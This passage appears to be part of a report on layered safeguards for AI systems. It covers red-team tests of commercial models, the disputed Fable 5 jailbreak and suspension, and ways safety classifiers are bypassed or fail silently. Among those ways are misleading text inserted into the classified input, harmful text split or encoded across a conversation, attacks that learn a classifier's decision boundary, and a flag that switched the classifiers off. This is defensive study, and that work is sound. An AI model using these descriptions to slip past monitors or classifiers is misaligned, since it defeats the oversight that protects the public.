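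Dung and Mai compared seven methods against seven conditions that might make them fail, such as a model pretending to be aligned or generalising dangerously from its training. They judged reinforcement learning from human feedback to be vulnerable to five of these conditions. They judged two related methods, one using feedback from an AI and one in which a weaker system supervises a stronger one, to be vulnerable to the same five and to collusion between AI systems. They judged methods that work on a model's internal representations, such as Circuit Breakers, to be vulnerable to only two.

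These judgements are tentative and rest on argument, not measurement. They concern catastrophic failures of highly capable systems, where the danger may come from the model itself rather than an attacker's prompt. Dung and Mai left monitoring out of the comparison, but they consider it a promising addition because it differs so much from the training methods. Their analysis gives some reason to doubt that more training of the same kind would protect a model as well as a different sort of safeguard would.

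### Choosing the next layer

The number of layers is a poor measure of how well a system is protected. Protection depends more on how much the safeguards differ in their training data, their methods and the parts of the system they monitor.

Safeguards with the same gap in their training data are likely to fail together. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, give the example of Telugu, an Indian language, written in Latin letters. If an input classifier cannot interpret it, an output classifier trained on similar data probably can't either, and adding a third classifier with the same gap would not help.

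Safeguards can also miss the same attack because of where they are placed in the system. An input classifier that reads only the user's message cannot detect an instruction in a document that the system retrieves later. Darapaneni and colleagues illustrate this with assumed detection rates. In their example, a model alone lets through 80% of such injections, and adding an input classifier reduces this to 76%. An output filter reduces it to 42%, and giving the untrusted documents to a separate model without tools reduces it to about 4%. The example shows why a developer should check which safeguards receive the text that contains an attack.

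*CivicShield* (2026) proposes that safeguards fail together less often when they rely on different features of the input, such as word patterns, meaning or the course of a conversation. Yang's results for rules and judges fit this idea. But *CivicShield* does not measure the effect, and Alotaibi and Ahmed found that even safeguards with very different mechanisms were not independent.

Even a safeguard that fails differently from the others adds little if it misses most attacks. Yang tested a list of 50 forbidden patterns that missed 85.7% of dangerous actions. When added to the four sets of three judges, the list caught a total of nine actions that the judges had missed, or only two when referrals to a human counted as catches. A developer can find out what a new safeguard would add by testing it on attacks that get past the existing ones, and then having red teamers attack the complete system.

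## Red-team tests of deployed systems and the Fable 5 suspension

Outside testers attack commercial AI systems much as a malicious customer would, with every safeguard switched on. This makes their tests more realistic than most experiments, but the testers usually cannot switch off one safeguard to measure what it adds. They can still compare products, or compare topics within one product when the developer has protected some topics more than others.

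### Expert hours needed to break a system

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, has tested more than 30 leading models since November 2023. To test safeguards, its experts try to find a universal jailbreak and record how long this takes. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two systems released six months apart. The experts broke the first in 10 minutes with an already public attack. Breaking the second took over seven hours, about 40 times as much effort, and required a new attack. Both attacks targeted biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended topics, and they worked about equally well.

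The institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested. The jailbroken systems answered nearly as accurately as a similarly capable model without safeguards. Anthropic's researchers had found that disguising requests made Claude Opus 4 much less accurate, but *AI Security Leaderboard* cites newer research in which this loss of accuracy disappears as models become more capable. Developers therefore cannot rely on jailbreaks to make a model's answers less accurate.

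The time an expert needs is a rough measure because it depends on skill and luck, and the 40-fold difference comes from a single pair of systems. The comparison also doesn't isolate the benefit of separate modules, because the institute links the progress to several changes that companies made in the same period, including new safety training, real-time monitoring with classifiers, and more effort to find and fix universal jailbreaks.

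Greater general ability explains little of the progress. The institute compared models' resistance to attacks from a public competition with their scores on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions. The scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). A more capable model can even be easier to attack if it understands a language or encoding that a weaker monitoring model does not. Ball and colleagues had studied this gap between model and monitor theoretically.

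### More and less guarded topics in one model

Comparing attacks on a single model removes some of the differences between systems. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's red teaming, Davies (2025) said his team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model on the biological misuse requests that its safeguards specifically covered, but only about 10 minutes on other harmful requests.

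This is close to a natural experiment. The company, the model's abilities, its general safety training and the attackers were the same for both kinds of request. The main difference was the extra protection for biology, and the attack on that topic took about 30 times as long. Davies found a smaller gap between the latest models of different companies, 30 minutes against five hours. If the model had no separate classifier for the less guarded topics, the 10-minute figure is also a rough estimate of how long general safety training alone delays an expert.

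Davies attributes the difference to targeted investment by companies, for example in separate classifiers and additional training. His figures therefore show that targeted protection can work, but not how much of it has to be separate from the model. Some topics may also be easier to protect than others. The institute notes that misuse can be easier to block without refusing legitimate requests when few of those requests resemble it, and this may apply to biological weapons more than to most other topics.

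### 1,500 attacks on each company's best model

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, has compared safeguards at several companies under nearly identical conditions. It published the first round of its *AI Security Leaderboard* in July 2026. The researchers began with 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, most of them adapted from public sources. These can be combined into more than 100 million attacks. The researchers tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced red teamer chose.

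The attacks were attempts to get help in five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. The researchers used language models to generate 72 requests for each area, then reviewed them. Half the requests asked for dangerous technical details without giving a purpose, and the other half openly stated a harmful intent.

Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers tested the attacks in three stages. An attack first had to succeed on at least half of 8 requests in an area, and then on at least half of 24 others. The researchers ran the remaining attacks on all 72 requests and counted those that succeeded on at least 75% as universal jailbreaks for that model and area. The table counts each attack once, even if it worked in several areas.

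| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The researchers also tested the older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and found no universal jailbreak for either. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost for Grok 4.5 at $24 if the attacker wants help only with cyberattacks.

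These costs assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what an attacker would spend. A search that finds nothing gives only a lower bound on the cost. If 3 in 1,000 random attacks were universal jailbreaks, a tester who tried 1,000 would still have about a 5% chance of finding none.

An automated judge scored the replies for compliance, relevance and harmful detail, and agreed with human reviewers on 89% of a sample. It wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of successful ones. At that miss rate, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and fall below the cut-off, so the true number of universal jailbreaks may be higher. But the scoring errors were too similar across models to explain the gap between the companies.

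The results for the two Grok versions resemble those Davies described. Expert-guided attacks produced 10 universal jailbreaks for biology on the older Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but the newer model was about as vulnerable or more so in the other four areas. In Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, said Gemini and Grok resist biological misuse much better than other kinds because developers started with biology and because dangerous requests are easier to separate from harmless ones in that field. By contrast, much of the sensitive knowledge about chemical weapons concerns manufacturing, which has many legitimate uses.

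FAR.AI used the same attacks to define a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets the standard if no known or easily discovered attack of these kinds can reliably get usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. FAR.AI says developers can meet it with defences that several companies already use and have described publicly, so a failure shows that the developer has not matched protections available elsewhere. A model that meets the standard may still be insecure, because the test leaves out many kinds of attack.

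### What the developers use

*AI Security Leaderboard* attributes the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences. Anthropic introduced its constitutional classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI introduced several layers of protection with ChatGPT Agent that July. Gleave describes the layers as refusal training; separate monitors for the user's input, the model's reasoning and its reply; probes on the model's activations; and later checks of customers' accounts.

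The leaderboard compares two companies whose layered defences are well documented with Google and SpaceXAI, whose defences, whatever they consist of, did much worse. Google and SpaceXAI may also use separate modules, since companies that offer models through an API usually add some, so the leaderboard does not compare systems that have modules with systems that have none.

Gleave's ranking of defences bears more directly on the choice between training and modules, although it is an expert's judgement, not a measurement. If he could have only one layer, he would choose a monitor that reads the whole transcript, and he would make the model reason before it answers. He says FAR.AI's red teamers can usually jailbreak the model itself but find it very hard to stop it from mentioning its harmful plan in its reasoning. As a second layer, he would train the model to reason about whether to refuse,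 which also makes its reasoning easier to monitor. He warns that because probes rely on the model's own activations, they can make safeguards more likely to fail together.

### Attackers who adapt

FAR.AI left out attacks that change in response to the model's replies because they cost too much to run at this scale. It says they are especially effective against the most robust systems, where fixed attacks tend to stop working. So the zeros in the table are weakest as evidence of robustness for the two models that did best.

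Cisco's tests of 15 commercial models show how much an adaptive attacker can change a ranking. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), the company tried both single prompts and attacks that developed over several turns. Only a few per cent of the single prompts succeeded against Claude models, but between 11% and 16% of the longer attacks did. The success rate rose from a few per cent to nearly 25% for GPT-5.4, and from about 18% to 73% for Gemini 3 Pro. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did relatively badly on single prompts but had the lowest rate on the longer attacks, about 8%.

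Longer attacks succeeded 88% of the time against Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode off, and about half as often with it on. FAR.AI ran most models at or near their highest reasoning level, so its figures for Grok and Gemini probably understate how vulnerable those models are at lower levels.

A fixed test and an expert attack gave very different results for GPT-5.5. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it, but the UK AI Security Institute found one for its cybersecurity safeguards in six hours of expert work, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. OpenAI says it has fixed the problem and that the version it launched blocked every serious cyber jailbreak its outside testers had verified. The two results are compatible because FAR.AI tested the model after its launch and used only fixed attacks.

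Even so, the best-defended systems now take a long time to break. Gleave estimates that a determined expert needs weeks to break OpenAI's or Anthropic's safeguards. He doubted for a decade that anyone could make AI systems robust, but he now thinks defenders have the advantage against people who want detailed help over many turns. Such an attacker has to keep the model complying for thousands of tokens without triggering a monitor. This reasoning applies to systems with monitors, so it gives less reason to trust trained refusal alone.

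The leaderboard's first round does not cover newer models such as GPT-6 Astra, for which OpenAI says it significantly strengthened protections against harmful cyber actions. A separate tracker from the security company Gray Swan includes newer models but mostly tests agents. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that prompt injections compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, the best result, and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. In the tracker's tests, safeguards against chemical and biological misuse also weakened under sustained pressure.

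### One model released in two versions

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on June 9, 2026. It offered Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a few trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5's safety therefore depended heavily on its safeguards.

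In the month before the release, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards. It also had people inside and outside the company try to jailbreak the system. The classifiers check conversations for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and the engineering of AI models.

In Anthropic's own apps, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers requests that the classifiers flag. API customers receive a refusal unless they have turned on the same fallback, as *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains. The fallback reduces the harm from wrongly flagged requests, because the user still gets an answer.

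### A disputed jailbreak

Shortly after the release, an anonymous jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and published screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that someone had bypassed the restriction on cyberattacks within days.

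Anthropic disputed this, telling SecurityWeek (*Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*) that Fable 5 had not written some of the published answers and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. It said Pliny had got the model to continue after it refused, a long-standing weakness of nearly all language models, but had not bypassed the separate classifiers. The company added that a wider review of recent use found no sign that anyone had obtained truly dangerous content.

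If Anthropic is right, trained refusal failed here and the separate classifiers did not. But the company was judging its own product, and outsiders could not check which requests the classifiers had examined or how they had scored them. The classifiers are also not reported to cover psychological manipulation, so Fable 5's own refusals may have been the only protection against it.

The two sides also used the word "jailbreak" differently. Anthropic reserved it for attacks that get past the core safeguards and give real help with something very dangerous. Schneier counted any bypass of the restriction. Anthropic's narrower meaning is more useful for estimating how much harm to expect, while the broader meaning is better for judging how easily a safeguard can be bypassed.

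### The Amazon report and the export controls

Amazon researchers then found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one. After the US government learned of their report, it placed export controls on both models on June 12. The controls barred all foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. According to Tom's Hardware, this included Anthropic's non-citizen staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

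The government and Anthropic explained the suspension differently. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problems. According to the security company F5 (2026), Anthropic argued publicly that a narrow jailbreak of a kind that affects every deployed model should not force the recall of a product with hundreds of millions of users.

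Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks. Several less capable ones, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the attack had exposed none of the abilities that make Mythos 5 unusually dangerous and had involved only routine defensive work.

This evidence suggests the incident gave attackers little they did not already have. But Anthropic agrees that the model did something the classifiers were set to block. The Amazon report, unlike Pliny's screenshots, is therefore an accepted case of text alone getting past a separate module.

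Anthropic responded by training a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic says the Center agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked closely with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model.

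The quick repair shows a practical advantage of separate classifiers. A developer can replace one in a few weeks without changing the main model, whereas retraining the model can affect its other abilities. Cao and colleagues found that their safest Llama version lost several points in general tests. But the 99% figure covers one known technique, and is little evidence of how well the new classifier would stop an attacker who looks for a new one. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gives no figure for this increase, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came from distinguishing harmful requests more accurately and how much from blocking more requests overall.

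### The safety margin

Many cybersecurity requests are useful to both attackers and defenders. Anthropic divides them into four categories.

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Break-in tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known legitimate users |
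| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, studying logs | Allow, apart from occasional errors |

The safety margin consists mostly of low-risk dual-use requests that the classifiers block as a precaution, along with some benign ones. Suppose a classifier scores the danger of requests from 0 to 100, and dangerous requests normally score above 60. If the developer blocks only scores above 60, an attacker can succeed by rewording a request so that its score falls from 65 to 55. If the developer blocks everything above 30, the same rewording fails. An attacker could still lower a score from 35 to 25, but a request that scored 35 was probably harmless.

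This makes serious jailbreaks harder, but it also makes the system less useful to people whose legitimate requests score between 30 and 60. Gleave reports that when he asked Fable 5 how sake is fermented, the system treated this as a biology question and passed it to Opus 4.8. He thinks wide margins are workable in biology but not in cybersecurity, because malicious system software can closely resemble an ordinary driver and AI companies earn much of their money from programming tools.

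The boundary between the second and third categories is also hard for a classifier to apply. Whether finding a flaw counts as high-risk depends on whether other widely available models could find it too. The correct category for the same request can therefore change when another company releases a better model.

Anthropic says the attacker in the Amazon case got only into the safety margin. This fits the vulnerabilities that other models could also find. It fits the demonstration code less well, because Anthropic lists exploit writing as high-risk and says its classifiers should block it. Anthropic treats the case as minor because much weaker models could write the same code. That shows the code gave an attacker little advantage, but not that the request fell within the margin.

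### A scale for severity

During the dispute, the government and the company had no common way to describe how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since drafted a scale with partners that include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0, which is only informational, to CJS-4, which is critical. Each step is meant to be several times as serious as the one below it. Assessors score a jailbreak on four points:

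- Capability gain: how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- Breadth: how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- Ease of weaponization: how little effort and skill someone needs to turn it into a working attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

The total determines a provisional level. Assessors may raise it if they think the score understates the danger, but not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, they stop and assign CJS-0. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed it then, when no other tool could find it, would have received a high score for capability gain, but one that reveals it today would receive CJS-0 because ordinary scanners already detect it.

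By this reasoning, the Amazon finding would probably rate very low. The scale could help a government avoid suspending a whole product over a minor bypass, but its ratings depend on which existing tools the assessors choose for comparison. Because the scale measures possible harm rather than the strength of the safeguards, an attack that reliably defeats a classifier rates CJS-0 if the answers give the attacker nothing new, even though the same weakness might let through something worse later.

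### The cost to ordinary users and testers

Independent benchmarks give some idea of how much Fable 5's safeguards interfered with harmless work. Testers ran them before the new classifier was introduced, so the results don't include the later increase in false refusals. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes how each group of testers handled requests that Opus 4.8 answered in place of Fable 5.

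Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, found that Opus 4.8 took over about 8% of the tasks in its general index from Fable 5, mostly science questions. Fable 5 still ranked first with those answers included. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 refused about 35%. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks it completed itself and 17.6% when the safeguards diverted work to Opus 4.8.

The effect was much larger in the guarded subjects. Vals AI, another testing company, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the model scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions it refused, ranking second. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, the score fell to 55.56%, ranking 94th. The same change lowered Fable 5's score on Vals AI's overall index only from 75.14% to 74.92%. An average over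 many subjects can therefore hide very high false refusal rates in a few of them.

The safeguards also made Fable 5 harder to test. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, recorded switches to Opus 4.8 only in a separate log, so testers had to search it to find out which model had done the work. ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic required customers to let it keep their prompts for 30 days, which would have exposed the private test questions.

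These refusals matter when comparing companies because FAR.AI's ranking counts jailbreaks without adjusting for false refusals. Fable 5 scored zero with safeguards that also blocked a large share of harmless science questions.

### Which safeguard stopped the attack

When Fable 5 declines a harmful request, either the model or a classifier may be responsible. Anthropic now notifies users when a classifier blocks a request, so a tester could count those cases separately. But the tester would not know from that count how many of those requests the model would have refused anyway.

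Comparing companies does not solve this problem either. Anthropic and OpenAI have both built separate monitors and invested in safety training, and a company that does one thoroughly is likely to do the other. Training alone might account for much of their success in FAR.AI's test. Deniz and colleagues tested Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models without any external filter and found that they resisted nearly all of the older attacks. FAR.AI's attacks combined mostly familiar techniques, so strong training could have stopped many of them too.

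Davies's comparison is more informative because it holds the company and the model constant, but the extra protection for biology could include both classifiers and training. Comparing Fable 5 with Mythos 5 would be a better test. Researchers could send the same attacks to both versions, record every classifier decision, and compare the replies. They would also need to know whether the two versions received the same refusal training, since Anthropic says only that Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Independent testers cannot do this because Anthropic has not released Mythos 5 to the public.

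## How safety modules are bypassed or fail unnoticed

When a safety module lets through something it should have stopped, at least one premise of the argument for a separate kernel does not hold. Attackers cause some of these failures. Others come from mistakes and can last for months because the system seems to work normally.

| Premise that fails | Bypass by an attacker | Silent failure |
|---|---|---|
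| Complete mediation | The attacker uses a path or topic the module does not cover | The module stops responding and the system lets requests through |
| Separate authority | The attacker's text misleads the module | A setting elsewhere in the software turns the module off |
| Correct judgement | The module has too little context, or the attacker learns from its refusals | The module meets unfamiliar text, or the model it guards changes |

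### Paths and topics that nobody checks

The simplest way to bypass a safety module is to use a route it does not cover. Microsoft 365 lets companies label emails as confidential and set data loss prevention (DLP) policies, which restrict what software may do with labelled material. Underhill reports in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls* (2026) that the assistant Copilot Chat summarised confidential emails even though such policies were active. Microsoft first identified the problem on 21 January 2026. According to Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails Despite DLP Safeguards*, a code error had exposed the Sent Items and Drafts folders. An ordinary request for a summary was enough to bypass the policies, without any attack on the system.

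Designers can avoid this kind of gap by checking labels at the single point where any email enters the model's input. If they check each folder separately, they have to remember every folder, including ones that colleagues add later.

Other gaps are deliberate. According to *Activating ASL3 protections*, Anthropic's May 2025 safeguards are not meant to address non-universal jailbreaks or harms unrelated to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic also lets some users access models whose output the classifiers do not restrict. These choices reduce false refusals and let legitimate specialists work, but they leave more of the protection to the model's own refusals. In Davies's tests of one model, experts got past the safeguards much faster on the less guarded topics.

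Rushby's printer program had a similar exemption from its kernel's rules, and engineers had to verify it separately. A developer can likewise list the exemptions for users and topics, test what each one allows, and remove any that nobody needs.

### Modules that the attacker's text can mislead

Many content classifiers are language models, so they can treat the text they are classifying as guidance on how to classify it. Such a module is vulnerable to prompt injection, as the main model is, even though it has its own weights.

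Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a year of tests in which government testers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) attacked several early versions of Constitutional Classifiers on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They found that false statements inserted into the text could get it past the classifier entirely. Anthropic says it has patched these vulnerabilities.

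Patching a safety classifier makes known versions of an attack less likely to work, but the classifier still reads the attacker's words, so it remains exposed to new ones. When a module checks actions, designers can remove this exposure by giving it only a few fixed fields, such as an amount and an account number. They can't do this for a chatbot's replies, because the module has to read a reply to judge it. They can instead train the classifier on attempts to mislead it and add a check that works differently.

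### Modules with too little context

Wang and colleagues divide guardrails by whether they examine individual tokens, a whole prompt or reply, or the entire conversation. A module can correctly classify everything it receives and still miss an attack when the harmful meaning depends on text it never receives.

The government testers found universal jailbreaks that split harmful text into harmless-looking pieces within a larger context. They also found one that encoded harmful exchanges in a way that Anthropic's standard detection methods missed. Anthropic restructured its safeguards in response to the encoded attack, because patching only that jailbreak would have left similar attacks open. Its later exchange classifier addresses the same problem by classifying the prompt and reply together.

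A classifier that reads more text in real time costs more to run and delays the answer. A developer can also run a slower check after the conversation, as Anthropic does with more powerful offline classifiers that look for jailbreaks. This check comes too late to block the answer, but the developer can train the faster classifier to block the attacks it finds.

A safety module can misclassify requests even when it has more context. X-Teaming got past guardrails that examined the whole conversation, and Fable 5's classifiers allowed the requests in the Amazon report.

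### What attackers learn from refusals

An attacker can learn from each refusal something about which requests a module blocks. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated attack that learns a classifier's decision boundary through repeated queries and generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The attack needs many queries, and the classifier blocks some of them, so developers can look for accounts with an unusual number of blocked requests. A classifier that judges each conversation separately cannot detect this pattern.

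A refusal can also reveal a secret, such as the existence of a protected file. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) therefore proposes recording every denied action and checking what the agent does next.

### Why a drop in detection is hard to notice

Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier blocks 95% of the harmful requests and 0.05% of the harmless ones. Then something goes wrong, and it blocks only 60% of the harmful requests.

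| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked | 95 | 60 |
| Harmless requests blocked | about 500 | about 500 |
| Total blocks | about 595 | about 560 |
| Harmful requests missed | 5 | 40 |

The classifier now misses eight times as many harmful requests, but total blocks fall by only 6%. Even with steady traffic, the daily total would vary by about 24 in either direction by chance, so a drop of 35 on one day would not stand out. The drop would become clearer over several weeks, but a holiday or a new group of customers could easily change the total by just as much.

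Complaints don't reveal the failure either, because the classifier still blocks harmless requests from as many users as before, and the people who got harmful answers have no reason to report them.

In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) examined 36 public incidents involving automated systems and judged 53% of them silent, meaning people discovered them only weeks or months later, through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. The incidents include invented legal citations and a chatbot's false promise about an airline refund, so they are only rough evidence about safety modules. Bajaj also notes that a known kind of monitor would have easily detected some of the silent failures.

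### Classifiers that were off for eleven months

Anthropic disclosed in its Risk Report of 14 August 2026 that its blocking classifiers for biological weapons had not been running on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company first deployed models with these classifiers in May 2025 but did not run them on the platforms until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

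The cause was a flag meant only for internal use. It turned off both blocking and logging, so flagged exchanges never reached a reviewer. An attacker on these platforms would not have needed to get past the classifiers. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic thinks an attacker could probably have got a job with one of these vendors.

To find out what had happened, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors had written during the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams produced 757 of these, and another 378 came from deliberate red teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-team transcripts, and found no clear misuse.

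Anthropic concluded that the gap very probably did not increase real-world risk. The review supports this but cannot prove it, because staff depended on a language model to choose what they read. Anthropic also raised its February estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low". The ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) lists this change under non-novel chemical and biological weapons. The company now thinks it is more likely to have similar problems that it hasn't found.

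Counting the recorded verdicts could have exposed the gap. If every exchange must have a verdict, even when the verdict is "harmless", a platform with millions of exchanges and no verdicts is easy to spot. This works only if logging is separate from blocking, so that no single setting can turn off both.

In 2026, misconfigured test environments gave Claude models internet access they were not supposed to have. One incident from January went unnoticed until August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

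### When the module does not answer

A separate module can time out, crash or return an answer the software can't read. Someone has to decide in advance what the system does when this happens.

Suppose the classifier in the example returns no result for 0.1% of requests. A fail-open system would let 1,000 unchecked requests through each day. If the failures were random, only one harmful request would go unchecked every ten days, and failing open would look reasonable. But an attacker who could cause the failures, or notice when they happened, could get all of their harmful requests through unchecked.

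A fail-closed system would instead refuse about 1,000 more harmless requests a day, tripling false refusals. A company might therefore choose to fail open, especially if its classifier is unreliable. It could also avoid some of these refusals while failing closed, by retrying the check or by sending the request to a less capable model that could do little harm with it.

Failing closed is practical, since Kairos and two of the coding agents that Li and colleagues tested do so. A developer can check whether a system fails closed by disconnecting the safety module in a test system and sending that system a request.

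### Confidence scores on unfamiliar text

Most classifiers produce a score, which the developer compares with a threshold. The score is well calibrated if the classifier's confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 90% of the judgements it makes with 90% confidence are correct. Researchers often measure calibration by the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

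*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found that classifiers built from language models tended to be overconfident and became badly calibrated under attack. High accuracy does not guarantee good calibration. In tests in *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the most accurate classifiers, but their confidence scores were less reliable than those of LLaDA-Guard, the study's own model, which had an average gap of about 9 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. The study also counted errors made with over 90% confidence, because a system that sends only uncertain cases for review would never catch them.

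One possible remedy is a second model that estimates how likely the classifier's decision is to be right. *CorrectGuard* (2026) tested several such models on datasets that differed from their training data. The best model's average confidence differed from its accuracy by about 21 percentage points. The estimates were still good at ranking right decisions above wrong ones. A developer could therefore use them to choose which decisions a person should review first, but could not assume that 95% of the decisions rated "95% certain" were right.

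Detection rates can also fall sharply on unfamiliar text. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, trained detectors on a mixture of harmful requests, prompt injections and harmless prompts. With false alarms held at 5%, a detector based on the language model RoBERTa caught about 96% of attacks from the same sources as its training data and 58% of attacks from a different benchmark. The drop is close to the one in the worked example, although the detector had only 694 training examples, far fewer than a commercial classifier would have.

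The performance of LLM Guard, an existing product, varied even more. On a large set of ordinary injections, it did about as well as the researchers' best detector. When the harmless prompts contained wording typical of attacks, it caught only 0.3% of the real attacks at the same 5% false alarm rate. Akinrele and Gowda calculated these rates by using each test set's correct labels to choose a threshold for that set. A deployed classifier keeps one threshold for all traffic, so its false alarms and missed attacks can both change when the traffic does.

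### A new model behind an old probe

A probe reads the activations of the model it guards, so a new version of the model can change what the probe's scores mean. Suppose harmless prompts score 0 on average and harmful prompts score 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. The developer sets the threshold at 2.33, so the probe flags 1% of harmless prompts and about 75% of harmful ones.

Now an update lowers every score by 1, and the developer leaves the threshold unchanged. The probe then flags only about 37% of harmful prompts. It still ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones as well as before, so AUC, the usual measure of a detector's quality, does not change. False alarms fall from 1% to 0.04%, so users might think the product has improved.

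In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested whether real model updates make unchanged probes fail. They trained probes on small open models, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and then switched to a newer version of the model without changing the probe. They tested 16 public updates, two of them on two datasets. The table shows four of the 18 results.

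| Update | False alarms | Harmful prompts caught | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to chat version | Rose from 1.01% to 15.12% | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, chat versions | More than doubled | 77.3% → 83.9% | 0.981 → 0.981 |
| Qwen2 7B to Qwen2.5 7B, chat versions | Hardly changed | 74.3% → 69.7% | 0.979 → 0.975 |
| Mistral 7B chat, version 0.1 to 0.2 | Fell to about an eighteenth | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

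False alarms at least doubled in ten of the 18 cases, fell by more than half in one and changed less in the other seven. The most common failure was therefore too many false alarms, which users would notice. The dangerous case was the second Mistral update, after which the probe caught half as many harmful prompts as before, with numbers close to those in the example above. AUC never changed by more than 0.006 in any of the 18 cases, so a developer who checked only AUC after each update would have found nothing wrong.

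An earlier study suggested the problem was more severe. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, added random noise to the internal representations that a toxicity classifier reads. The classifier's AUC fell from about 0.85 to 0.50, no better than chance. Its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and it made 72% of its errors with high confidence.

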